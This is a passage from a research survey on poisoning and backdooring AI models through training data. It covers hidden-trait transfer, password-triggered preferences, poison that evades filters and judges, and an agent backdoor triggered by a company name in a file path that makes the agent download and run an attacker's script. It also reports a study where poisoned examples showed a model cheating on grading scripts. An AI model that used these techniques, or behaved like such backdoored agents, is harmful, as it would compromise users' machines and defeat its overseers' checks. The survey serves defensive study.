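Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. The add-on's size depends on a setting called the rank. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and one for eagles at rank 64, and neither transferred when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on the student seeing the same system prompt in testing as in training. In one case, a student answered "wolf" 50% of the time with the same prompt but only 13% without it. The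 prompt worked as an accidental trigger, so an owner who tested the model without it could have missed most of the effect.

The signal can also arise without a teacher. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) trained models on truly random numbers and changed the models' favourite animals by leaving chosen numbers out of the loss. A data supplier can't control the loss in this way. The numbers that worked also varied between models, and even between seeds for the same model, which would make such a signal hard to prepare for somebody else's training run.

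### Faithful paraphrases

Numbers are an unusual kind of training data. Gisler and colleagues tested ordinary sentences with fixed meanings, so the teacher could influence only the wording. They used a system prompt to tell GPT-4.1 nano to love a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals. A second model scored each paraphrase for faithfulness, and they discarded any that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 or mentioned the animal. They then trained another copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

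They also tried sentences that contradicted the teacher's preference. For instance, a teacher told to love dolphins had to paraphrase a sentence calling them vicious bullies. The table shows how much more often the student named the animal as its favourite, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a teacher without the prompt.

| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences against the animal |
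|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |
| Owl | +3.6 points (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 points | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 points | – |

Students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases of the hostile sentences showed no significant change, so training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain the increase. According to a stricter check, the dolphin teacher had softened or reversed the meaning of only 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases. But Gisler and colleagues didn't have people check the paraphrases, so slight differences in meaning may remain.

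*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) appears to contradict the result from Gisler and colleagues. It compares the teacher to a random network, whose outputs lose their link to the trait after even small changes, and cites earlier evidence that paraphrasing destroys the signal. But in Gisler and colleagues' experiment, the teacher wrote the paraphrases, and nobody reworded them afterwards. Both results can be right if the signal lies in the teacher's choice of words. Gisler and colleagues also used the same model as teacher and student, which met the usual condition that the two share a starting point.

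### Phantom Transfer across model families

Draganov and colleagues removed that condition. *Phantom Transfer*, released in February 2026 and later revised, uses Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 everyday instructions of the kind developers use to train chat models. The teacher, Gemma-3-12B or GPT-4.1, wrote new answers under a system prompt that told it to admire one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The teacher also had to keep its answers very short, which gave the dataset an innocent purpose and left little room for open praise.

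Two filters then removed suspicious answers. One searched for about 100 word patterns connected with the target. The other was a language model that had been told about the attack and rated each answer three times for any favourable sentiment. Draganov and colleagues discarded an answer if any of its ratings was above zero. This left answers such as "59°" in reply to a request to convert 15 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit.

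They fine-tuned four student models on these answers and asked each one 50 versions of a question about its favourite religion, president, leader or country. The table shows how often each student named the target. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the admiring prompt named the target at most 2% of the time.

| Teacher and target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma-3-12B | OLMo-2-13B |
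|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3: Catholicism | 80% | 66% | 62% | 42% |
| Gemma-3: Reagan | 84% | 76% | 92% | 74% |
| Gemma-3: Stalin | 16% | 65% | 18% | 2% |
| Gemma-3: UK | 44% | 46% | 34% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1: Catholicism | 96% | 20% | 10% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1: Reagan | 92% | 42% | 34% | 68% |
| GPT-4.1: Stalin | 2% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4.1: UK | 90% | 62% | 10% | 28% |

Gemma's data worked on models from other families, so a shared starting point can't be the whole explanation. Sharing one may still help, since GPT-4.1's data worked best on GPT-4.1 itself for every target except Stalin. When a smaller dataset from Gemma-3 was tested on three more student models, success ranged from 6% to 96%.

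The strength of the effect is hard to predict. In tests with 30 public figures as targets, Gemma-3-12B named Albert Einstein 56 percentage points more often after training, but its answers about Pablo Picasso and Al Capone didn't change. The attack worked for more of the targets on the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma-3 than on the smaller versions. It can also change a model's claims about itself. After training on data written for that purpose, a Llama model said 56% of the time that it was conscious, compared with 16% after clean training.

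All the examples in the main experiments came from the admiring teacher, and few suppliers could arrange that. When Draganov and colleagues mixed in clean examples, success depended on the poisoned share of the data. A set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one with 4,000 and 6,000, since both were 40% poisoned. A supplier of 1% of a bank's training text would therefore probably gain little from this method. Some other attacks on language models depend on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share.

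Poisoning also worked better with open-ended requests, such as describing a scary situation. With 5,000 poisoned answers to such requests, Gemma-3 named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to more constrained requests. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn shared associations between phrasing and a religion or country in their original training. Open-ended requests give the teacher more freedom to express these associations, which a student from another family would also have learned.

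Draganov and colleagues couldn't reproduce the effect with a steering vector. The vector made Gemma-3-4B praise the target openly, yet students trained on that text named the target or something similar at most 26% of the time. They call this result confusing, and it leaves open whether their attack works the same way as the number experiments.

### Eleven defences applied to the data

Draganov and colleagues then tested whether cleaning the data would stop the attack. Some of the defences used information that no real owner would have. One filter could compare the data with a clean version of the same dataset, and a language-model judge received a full description of the attack and its target. Another defence used a different model to rewrite every answer. A fourth used a classifier, trained on thousands of real poisoned examples for the same four targets, to detect the remaining poisoned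 examples. The table gives results for GPT-4.1 mini trained on Gemma-3's data.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 76% | 65% | 46% |
| Remove 10% at random | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies | 72% | 84% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies, with a clean copy | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge looking for suspicious themes | 74% | 62% | 47% | 34% |
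| Judge told about the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Rewrite every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Four outlier detectors (lowest to highest) | 50–72% | 64–82% | 49–76% | 30–36% |
| Classifier trained on the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

Ten of the eleven were real attempts to find or neutralise the poison, and the other, random removal, was a control. The four outlier detectors (activation clustering, spectral signatures, SPECTRE and isolation forest) look for unusual examples in numerical summaries of the text. Each result comes from a single training run and 50 questions, so small differences mean little.

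Rewriting was the most effective of the first six defences. It lowered the average success rate across all four students and targets to 36%, compared with 56% after random removal. Most of the effect still survived, which is further evidence against the random-network account, in which even slight changes should destroy the signal.

The judges and word filters flagged at most 5.8% of the poisoned examples, about the same share as in clean data. But the same kinds of filter caught every example of a standard backdoor that used an odd trigger word.

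Draganov and colleagues' own classifier stopped the attack for Stalin, although they write that nobody can filter out the poison even when they know how it got there. When sorting single examples into five classes, the classifier was right about 30% to 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. That is too inaccurate for cleaning a dataset, but someone checking only whether a whole dataset is poisoned can combine weak evidence from thousands of examples. An owner who suspects a particular target could generate labelled examples as the attacker does and train such a classifier. The poisoned data therefore don't seem undetectable in the cryptographic sense.

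Some traces are visible in hindsight. The judge that knew about the attack removed the password "Vostok77" from the Stalin data and "Tea. Rain.", given as two examples of a liquid, from the UK data. Most other examples look ordinary, and Draganov and colleagues didn't test whether human reviewers could see a pattern across many of them.

### A preference tied to a password

A model that keeps naming Reagan is easy to detect by asking it about presidents. Draganov and colleagues therefore made a version in which a preference for Catholicism was meant to appear only when the user mentions Reagan. A teacher model with a preference for Reagan reworded the instructions, and one with a preference for Catholicism wrote the answers. Filters removed explicit references to Reagan and Catholicism. Half of the 50,000 training examples came from this process and half were clean.

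All four students named Catholicism more often when the question mentioned Reagan than when it mentioned robotics or jazz, or had no added topic. The backdoor also survived the fully informed judge and the rewriting of every answer. As in the hidden-trigger attack on photographs, the trigger didn't appear in the poisoned examples, so Kaneko's theorem doesn't cover this attack.

The trigger is more a theme than a fixed string. Mentioning the United States also raised the rate at which the model expressed a preference for Catholicism, though less than mentioning Reagan did. The attack worked much worse with the roles reversed, when Catholicism was the trigger and Reagan was the preference.

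Draganov and colleagues then audited the trained models. They used Petri, a tool in which one language model questions another and a third judges the conversation, but its scores barely separated poisoned models from a clean one. They also asked the models directly about their favourite thing and their loyalties, and had GPT-5 judge whether anything seemed wrong. The table shows how often GPT-5 flagged a problem after these direct questions, and how often its explanation mentioned the trigger or target.

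| Model | Always favours Reagan: suspicious | Reagan mentioned | Password version: suspicious | Reagan or Catholicism mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 100% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 | 100% | 30% | 80% | 0% |
| OLMo-2 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Clean Gemma-3 | 30% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

Without a password, a few general questions were enough to arouse suspicion, but often not enough to identify the trait. The password hid the change in three models, but Gemma-3 still looked suspicious 80% of the time. The only clean model in the comparison was a Gemma-3, so the results for the other three have no proper baseline.

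In another test, the auditors wrote the first words of a reply and let the model finish it. They could not run this test on the two GPT models, whose owner does not allow it. The test flagged the password version of Gemma-3 in 50% of runs and the password version of OLMo-2 in 10%, compared with 40% for the clean model.

### Who can find the trait

An owner who only reads the training text is in the weakest position. One who questions the finished model is better off, unless the trait appears only under a certain condition. Access to the weights may help further. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified nearly every student's hidden trait from the weights of that one student, including traits that never showed in the pictures the student helped to generate. Egan and colleagues recovered unknown traits by comparing the weight changes from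 several datasets by the same teacher, but they left conditional traits to later work.

These experiments show that a data supplier can change a model's behaviour through text that passes close inspection, without knowing the seed or, in Phantom Transfer, even the model family. The supplier can also make the change partly conditional. Both abilities help an attacker, but the attacker isn't the only one who can exploit the resulting weakness. Anyone who puts Reagan's name into a question about religion can set off the backdoor, so it isn't unelicitable. Someone who saw a few triggered questions could easily write more, so it isn't non-replicable either. A preference for a religion is also a mild fault compared with approving a bad loan, and none of the password tests involved anything more harmful.

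A long random password would be much harder to guess than the name of a president. But if Phantom Transfer works through associations that most language models share, a random password would also be much harder to plant, because no model has associations with it before training. An owner could then search for a planted password by trying well-known people, places and ideas and checking for answers that change when they shouldn't.

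## Large-scale training studies and evidence from the field

In the experiments so far, the altered data was already in the training set. An outsider first has to get the data past the developer's filters. Its effect then has to survive any further training. Researchers have studied both problems mainly with large language models, because developers train these on text from much of the public web.

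### Ways into the training data

Many large collections of captioned pictures are lists of web addresses, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, pointed out that whoever owns an address can change the picture there after the list is published. Domain names expire when their owners stop paying, and then anyone can buy them. In 2023, $60 a year would have bought control over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million pictures. The buyer can't change the captions, but can choose addresses whose captions suit the attack.

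Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets distributed as lists of image links. Over six months, they could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they sent back only error messages. They then replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025%, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is vulnerable in a different way. Developers train on snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which Wikipedia made twice a month by copying the articles in a predictable order. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone changes an article just before it is copied, the change stays in the snapshot permanently.

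The maintainers of six of the ten picture lists responded by adding cryptographic hashes, which let a developer check that a picture hasn't changed since the maintainer listed it. Three large collections that came out later had no hashes. A hash can't reveal changes an attacker made before the maintainer listed the picture.

An attacker can also plant text in training data through comment sections, without buying anything. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examines how many planted comments would get through a developer's filters. The researchers put comments into stored copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters behind Dolma 3, an open training set. The table shows the share that passed each stage, out of those that reached it.

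| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives conversion to plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes general rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All stages together | 0.13% |

At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 randomly chosen pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the training set, or roughly 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections. Graf and colleagues never posted on live websites, where moderators and spam filters would stop some of the comments. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed planted gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

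Developers also choose some datasets deliberately, often because training on them raises a model's score on a well-known test. Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets that raise scores in this way. They altered 2% to 10% of the examples for three language tasks and fine-tuned two small models. When the attacker controlled only the training data, not the test, scores rose by 2 to 37 percentage points, and the backdoor worked on at least 92% of new triggered inputs. For two of the tasks, the comparison was with the model before any fine-tuning, so a clean version of the data might have raised scores just as much.

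Some developers train on test questions or reworded versions of them. When Wu and colleagues had three commercial models reword poisoned questions, the rewording removed all the triggers made of rare words and almost all those made of invisible characters. Triggers based on the topic or the layout of the answer options nearly always survived. The altered examples had wrong answers, so a careful reader could have caught them. Wu and colleagues ran each test once and did not study whether real developers would adopt such data.

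### How many documents a backdoor takes

Larger models train on more text, so researchers had generally assumed that attackers would need more poisoned documents to affect them. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from random weights, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared in the input. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, then the trigger phrase, then several hundred random tokens.

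The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. When they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, the attack's success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. This is probably because clean examples never contain the trigger, so training on them barely weakens the planted behaviour.

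The number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine whether an attack works. In Phantom Transfer, success depended on their share of the data. Clean data can even strengthen a backdoor. *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found this with small models and datasets built for the purpose. In one test, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on programming tasks under an instruction that its only goal was to pass the grading script. A model trained on these alone gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time, roughly as often as before training. When clean examples with an ordinary instruction made up 80% of the data, the rate of misaligned answers rose to 16% under the cheating instruction and stayed the same under the ordinary one.

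Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data alone, the special instruction and the type of task always occur together, so nothing in the data links the bad behaviour to the instruction rather than the task. Clean examples of the same task without the instruction provide that link. A bank that tested a supplier's dataset by training a model on it alone could therefore miss a backdoor that appears once the bank adds its own clean records.

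### A backdoor that survives clean training

An attacker gains little from making a model write gibberish, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behaviour survives this training. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that carries out requests by typing commands into a computer. This further training had three stages: worked examples, human preferences between pairs of answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

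The attacker wanted the agent to download and run a script from a particular web address whenever the trigger appeared. The attacker could rewrite the script at any time to change what it did on the user's computer, without touching the model again. One trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", the name of an AI company. The other was a string of rare characters that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The table shows how often the finished agents produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

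| Model size | Company name: any of 32 tries | Company name: single try | Rare string: any of 32 tries | Rare string: single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues' figure of 92.7% is the share of requests for which the agent produced the command at least once in 32 tries. An agent that produced the command on 2% of independent tries would score about 48% by this measure. On a single try, the largest agent produced it about half the time. The more generous measure is still relevant because an attacker with many potential victims may need only one success.

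Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. For the largest model with the company-name trigger, the 32-try figure was 92.0% after the first stage of clean training, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. Before those stages it had averaged 30%, because the model hadn't yet learned the format of the requests. Results varied a lot between training runs, especially for the middle-sized model, which ranged from 24% to 84% after the last stage.

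Ordinary testing would not have exposed the poisoning. The poisoned agents never produced the command on a standard set of 300 command-line requests, and did so in at most 0.06% of samples on the rare-string tasks with the trigger removed. On general tests after pretraining, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

Those controls do not fully rule out false alarms for the company-name trigger. Its test requests were for help setting up software, and at least some mentioned a remote set-up script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. The rare-string tests excluded such requests, which may explain part of the large difference between the two triggers. A fuller check would use the same set-up requests with another company's name in the path.

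The form of the poisoned documents also had a large effect on the attack's success. Some documents imitated a conversation in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software change. With the company-name trigger and the largest model, the 32-try success rate was 92.7% for the prose documents and 3.2% for the conversations. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned way of replying but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

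When a trigger occurs naturally, the attacker also doesn't have to insert it into the agent's input later. The victim supplies it by working on files with the company's name in the path. The backdoor worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned documents.

### Where the large studies disagree

In the study by Hu and colleagues, a poisoning rate of 0.1% meant about 500,000 documents, or 2,000 times as many as Souly and colleagues needed. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, the largest model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of requests with the rare string. With 50,000 documents the figure was lower, at 0.8%, so the results at these low rates are mostly noise from single training runs.

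These results are compatible with the finding that about 250 documents are enough. Hu and colleagues kept the total amount of text fixed, so the number of poisoned documents and their share fell together, and the experiment can't show which mattered. They also set a harder goal, since their model had to reproduce an exact command, in a format absent from the poisoned text, after three rounds of clean training. Souly and colleagues measured gibberish during pretraining. The figure of 250 is best read as the number of documents needed for one simple behaviour, and nobody has shown that so few are enough for more complicated ones.

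Findings on model size conflict more sharply. Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept the backdoor better, but Graf and colleagues found that larger models lost more of the poison's effect in later training. Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text with short passages favouring one brand over another, such as Citroën over Renault. This raised the preference for the favoured brand by 19 percentage points in their largest model (1.3 billion parameters), but only 2.6 points remained after clean fine-tuning. Their smallest model (65 million parameters) kept 7.4 of 18.6 points.

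The two teams planted different things, which may account for this. A general preference between brands has no trigger, so ordinary conversations during fine-tuning may weaken it, while a rule about certain file paths rarely comes up in them. Graf and colleagues also reused 40 short question-and-answer pairs for each pair of brands, whereas Hu and colleagues spread their rule over 10,000 topics and dozens of writing styles. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. The most capable commercial models are also far larger than any in these studies.

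Further training can also make a backdoor stronger. Zhang (2026), in *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, poisoned fine-tuning data to teach agents to consult an outside service that the attacker runs. The attack succeeded at most 0.2% of the time after fine-tuning, so an owner who tested the model then would probably have missed it. Reinforcement learning with clean data raised the rate to 40–98% on tasks like those in training and 13–30% on new ones. The service gave correct answers, so agents that used it earned higher rewards. Its answers during training could also give the model preferences, for instance for a brand, that remained when the model no longer called the service.

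An attacker who runs a web address or service has some exclusivity without cryptography. Anyone can put "anthropic" in a file path, but only the person who controls the address decides what the downloaded script does. This is weaker protection than a secret key, because the model's owner can easily block the address after seeing the command, and someone else can buy the domain and take over the attack if the attacker stops paying for it.

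The poisoned text in these studies was not well hidden. Souly and colleagues used visible gibberish, and all 500,000 documents that Hu and colleagues planted linked the trigger to the same command and web address, so a developer who knew what to search for could have found every one. The prose documents would not stand out to somebody skimming a few pages, but they are much less hidden than a faint change to a photograph or a teacher model's choice of words. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that an outsider's text can reach a model and keep its effect than that it can also escape a determined search.

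### Attacks and demonstrations outside the laboratory

People already use these routes for other purposes. Carlini and colleagues describe attackers who buy expired domains to spread malware or steal data, and vandals often edit Wikipedia. Graf and colleagues compare their comment attack to the networks of automated accounts that spread propaganda to human readers. So an attacker would need no unusual skills to plant text on the web. There is much less evidence that anyone has used these methods to put a backdoor in a deployed model.

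Carlini and colleagues looked for such attacks in two of the picture lists by searching for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. For CC3M, the older list, they had the original files and could detect any change. They checked every domain with more than ten pictures and found only one that met both conditions, which belonged to a speculator showing advertisements. For LAION-400M, they had only numerical summaries of the originals, and they inspected a few thousand of the millions of domains with changed pictures. They found nothing malicious there either, but the search would have missed alterations that barely changed those summaries, and a hidden perturbation could be one of these.

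The best candidate for a real case is DeepSeek R1, a Chinese language model from 2025. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that users could then get around the model's safety restrictions. The paper's source is an account that Pliny co-wrote. Confirming this account would require evidence that the planted text was in DeepSeek's training data, and ideally a comparison with a version of the model trained without it. Other people also publish instructions for getting around safety restrictions, so the model could have learned a similar response from their text.

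If the account is right, it would show that one person without access to a developer's systems can influence a major model through its training data. It would not be an example of a hidden weakness that only the adversary can use, because the text was in public repositories, Pliny described the method openly, and other users could exploit the result.

Reports of AI supply-chain attacks often combine this threat with others. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, November 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can each lead to an attacker's code running on a victim's computer. An owner who trains on a poisoned dataset is in the bank's position, but one who downloads a poisoned checkpoint faces an adversary who controlled the model itself.

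Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also distinguishes behaviour trained into a model's weights from ordinary malware hidden in its files. The malware can run as soon as somebody loads the model, whatever the weights contain. Security scanners can look for it as they would in any other software, but they aren't designed to find a backdoor in the weights.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* clearly demonstrates a poisoned model. A researcher trained code-repair models that fixed security flaws correctly in every project but, when the code came from Linux, also added a line that printed "Hacked". The trigger was the general look of the project, including its file paths and coding style, so there was no secret word to search for. The researcher controlled the fine-tuning and attacked nobody, so the result shows what a downloaded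 model could contain but provides little evidence on whether a data supplier could produce the same behaviour in a model that someone else trains.

Real attackers have also attacked AI users without tampering with any model's training. 404 Media's *Microsoft Hacked to Deliver Malware to Claude and Gemini Users* reports that Microsoft shut down more than 70 of its own code repositories after hackers planted malware in them. According to one group of security researchers, the malware would steal login details when someone opened the code in an AI coding tool. The hackers got into public code that many people trusted, which is also what an attacker would want to do to poison training data.

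The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attacks are rare. If a backdoor almost never goes off by accident, ordinary users have nothing to report. If an attacker used one, the victim would first see the damage, such as a stolen password or a bad loan. A log might show that an agent had run a strange command, but the cause could be a malicious web page the agent had just read, a tampered checkpoint or an ordinary mistake. To trace the attack to the training data, an investigator would have to find the responsible documents among billions, and the developer would need to have kept the text and records of its origin. The DeepSeek case became public because the person behind it chose to describe it, but someone planning to profit from a backdoor would have good reason to keep it secret.

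## Tests of whether the owner can find or remove the weakness

An owner can search the training data or the finished model for a planted weakness before any attack happens. Some methods try to make the weakness harmless without finding it. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every search must assume something about the data or the attack, because a trigger is just another feature of the data.

### Triggers and ordinary features

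The planted pictures of cats in hats were plausible and correctly labeled, so a detector that flagged them would also have to flag real photographs of cats in hats. The tennis-ball trigger is a harder case because it comes from an ordinary ImageNet class and nobody planted it. Deer antlers have a similar effect on CIFAR-10.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one behind the stability attack, looked for such triggers systematically in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They downloaded 56 normally trained models and found 315 working triggers, at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet network give the same wrong answer on 94% of 50,000 test pictures. Adding the word "tomatoes" changed the verdict of a model that judges film reviews on 90% of test reviews. Scanners designed for planted backdoors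 found at most 65 of these weaknesses.

So an owner who finds a working trigger hasn't shown that anyone tampered with the data. An attacker can also exploit one of these natural triggers without having poisoned the model, since anyone with the weights can run the same search. The trigger's origin may not matter much to an owner who only wants a safe model. Tao and colleagues retrained models to resist the triggers they had found, which removed the weaknesses they studied and lowered accuracy by less than 2%.

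A search also covers only the kinds of trigger that somebody thought to look for. To test this, the same researchers tried small changes to a picture's frequency spectrum, a kind of trigger that no earlier attack in their collection had used. They found one that worked on 89% of pictures on average across 20 models.

### Screening the training data

The spectral signatures method looks for outliers among a model's internal representations of its training data. Activation clustering sorts those representations into groups and looks for a suspicious group. Both rely on poisoned and clean examples having different representations. In *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled*, Pal, Yao and colleagues (2024) point to attacks from 2023 that were designed to remove this difference and defeated such methods.

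They also reviewed nine earlier methods for identifying poisoned examples. Each needed either a separate set of clean data or a threshold the owner had to set by hand. The bank may have neither, since it doesn't know how many records the supplier altered.

One of the nine multiplies a picture's pixel values by 2, 3 and so on up to 12, and scores the picture by how often the model's answer stays the same. A poisoned picture should score high, because the trigger controls the answer even when everything else is too bright to recognise. But Pal and colleagues found that some triggers vanish as the pixels reach their maximum value, while dark objects in clean pictures can stay recognisable. Their version applies the test only to the part of the picture that most affects the model's answer. It needs no clean data or threshold, and it often beat the earlier methods, improving the average detection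 score by about 4% to 36%.

Khaddaj and colleagues chose an assumption tied to the attack's success. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset, meaning that each extra training example containing it changes the model more than an extra example of any other feature with the same number of examples. If $g(k)$ is the model's average score on examples with a feature when $k$ other examples with that feature are in the training set, the feature's strength is

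$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k)$$

For a successful backdoor, $g$ is low when the training set contains no poisoned examples and high when it contains all of them, so $g$ must rise steeply somewhere in between. If a natural feature is even stronger, it would make a better trigger than the planted one.

Because the owner doesn't know which feature to measure, Khaddaj and colleagues used their 100,000 models, trained on random halves of the data, to estimate how much each training example affected a model's answer on every other example. Poisoned examples should form a group whose members strongly support one another. Finding the best group exactly is impractical, so they ran an approximate search many times and removed the 10% of examples that turned up most often.

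The table compares this method with three others on CIFAR-10. It gives accuracy on test pictures with the trigger added, so a figure near 86% means the defence has stopped the attack. Inverse self-paced learning assumes that poisoned examples don't help a model classify clean ones.

| Poisoned pictures | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Retraining on subsets |
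|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5%, wrong labels | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| 5%, wrong labels | 13% | 13% | 14% | 86% | 83% |
| 5%, correct labels, pictures made harder | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| 10%, correct labels, ordinary pictures | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

Retraining on subsets was the only method that worked in all eight tests, though inverse self-paced learning did slightly better in six. Discarding many clean examples lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points.

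The test in the second row also had to be adjusted. With 5% of the pictures poisoned, half the dataset contained enough poison to bring the backdoor to full strength. Adding more examples made no difference, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The researchers instead trained on 30% of the data and removed 20% of the examples, which fixed the problem. They knew how much poison there was, but the bank would have to try several settings and judge the results without knowing this.

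All the attacks in these tests put the trigger in the training pictures. No training picture contains the trigger in the hidden-trigger attacks on photographs, so this method would need a different definition of strength to cover them. Phantom Transfer, an attack on text, survived activation clustering, spectral signatures and most of the other defences its creators tried.

### Searching the trained model

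An owner can also feed possible triggers to the finished model and watch for a change in behaviour. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 poisoned language models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, to test such searches. They assume the defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

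Three methods that used gradients to construct a trigger never recovered the planted one. They found strings that made the model misbehave for other reasons, and they would have found such strings in many unpoisoned models too. Testing candidates individually worked better. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to roughly 150 test prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

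Those figures show that a defender can often recognise a trigger, but they overstate the chance of finding one, because Hughes and colleagues put the planted trigger on the list of candidates. The trigger was also short, and a defender looking for a pair of tokens from that list would have 576 million combinations to try. Unlike this defender, an owner who trained the model can search the training data, which contains any trigger that appears in the poisoned text. Searching those strings would be much easier than searching all possible strings, but it wouldn't help against a password that the training text never contains.

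Some poisoned models were also so easy to mislead that the trigger didn't stand out. In one, 97% of random tokens made it label a harmful message as safe. In another, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues could filter out most of the false candidates with a second measurement of how strongly the input affects the link between the model's weights and the behaviour. Planted triggers tended to weaken that link, while most other misleading tokens didn't.

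When a trigger was based on meaning, it was easier to find inputs close to it but harder to identify the exact trigger. A model trained to misbehave when it saw phrases referring to Joe Biden also misbehaved for phrases referring to Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time. An owner could therefore find this weakness by testing phrases for another president. But when the planted behaviour was hostility towards one named person, searching for tokens didn't help an owner who had no reason to suspect that person was the target.

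In February 2026, Microsoft announced a scanner that prompts the model to repeat poisoned examples it has memorised and looks for recurring strings. It needs neither a list of candidates nor a known bad behaviour. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still flag none of the 13 about a quarter of the time.

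The method depends on the model reproducing its poisoned training data. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested this on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it.

Kaneko proved that if a search produces a good set of labelled triggers, the owner can learn the rule from them. The owner may also be able to catch triggers as they arrive without learning the rule. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes simple detectors that used a model's activations to tell, almost perfectly, when a backdoor was about to act. Researchers had planted those backdoors for the purpose, so nobody knows how well the detectors would work against an attacker who had prepared for them.

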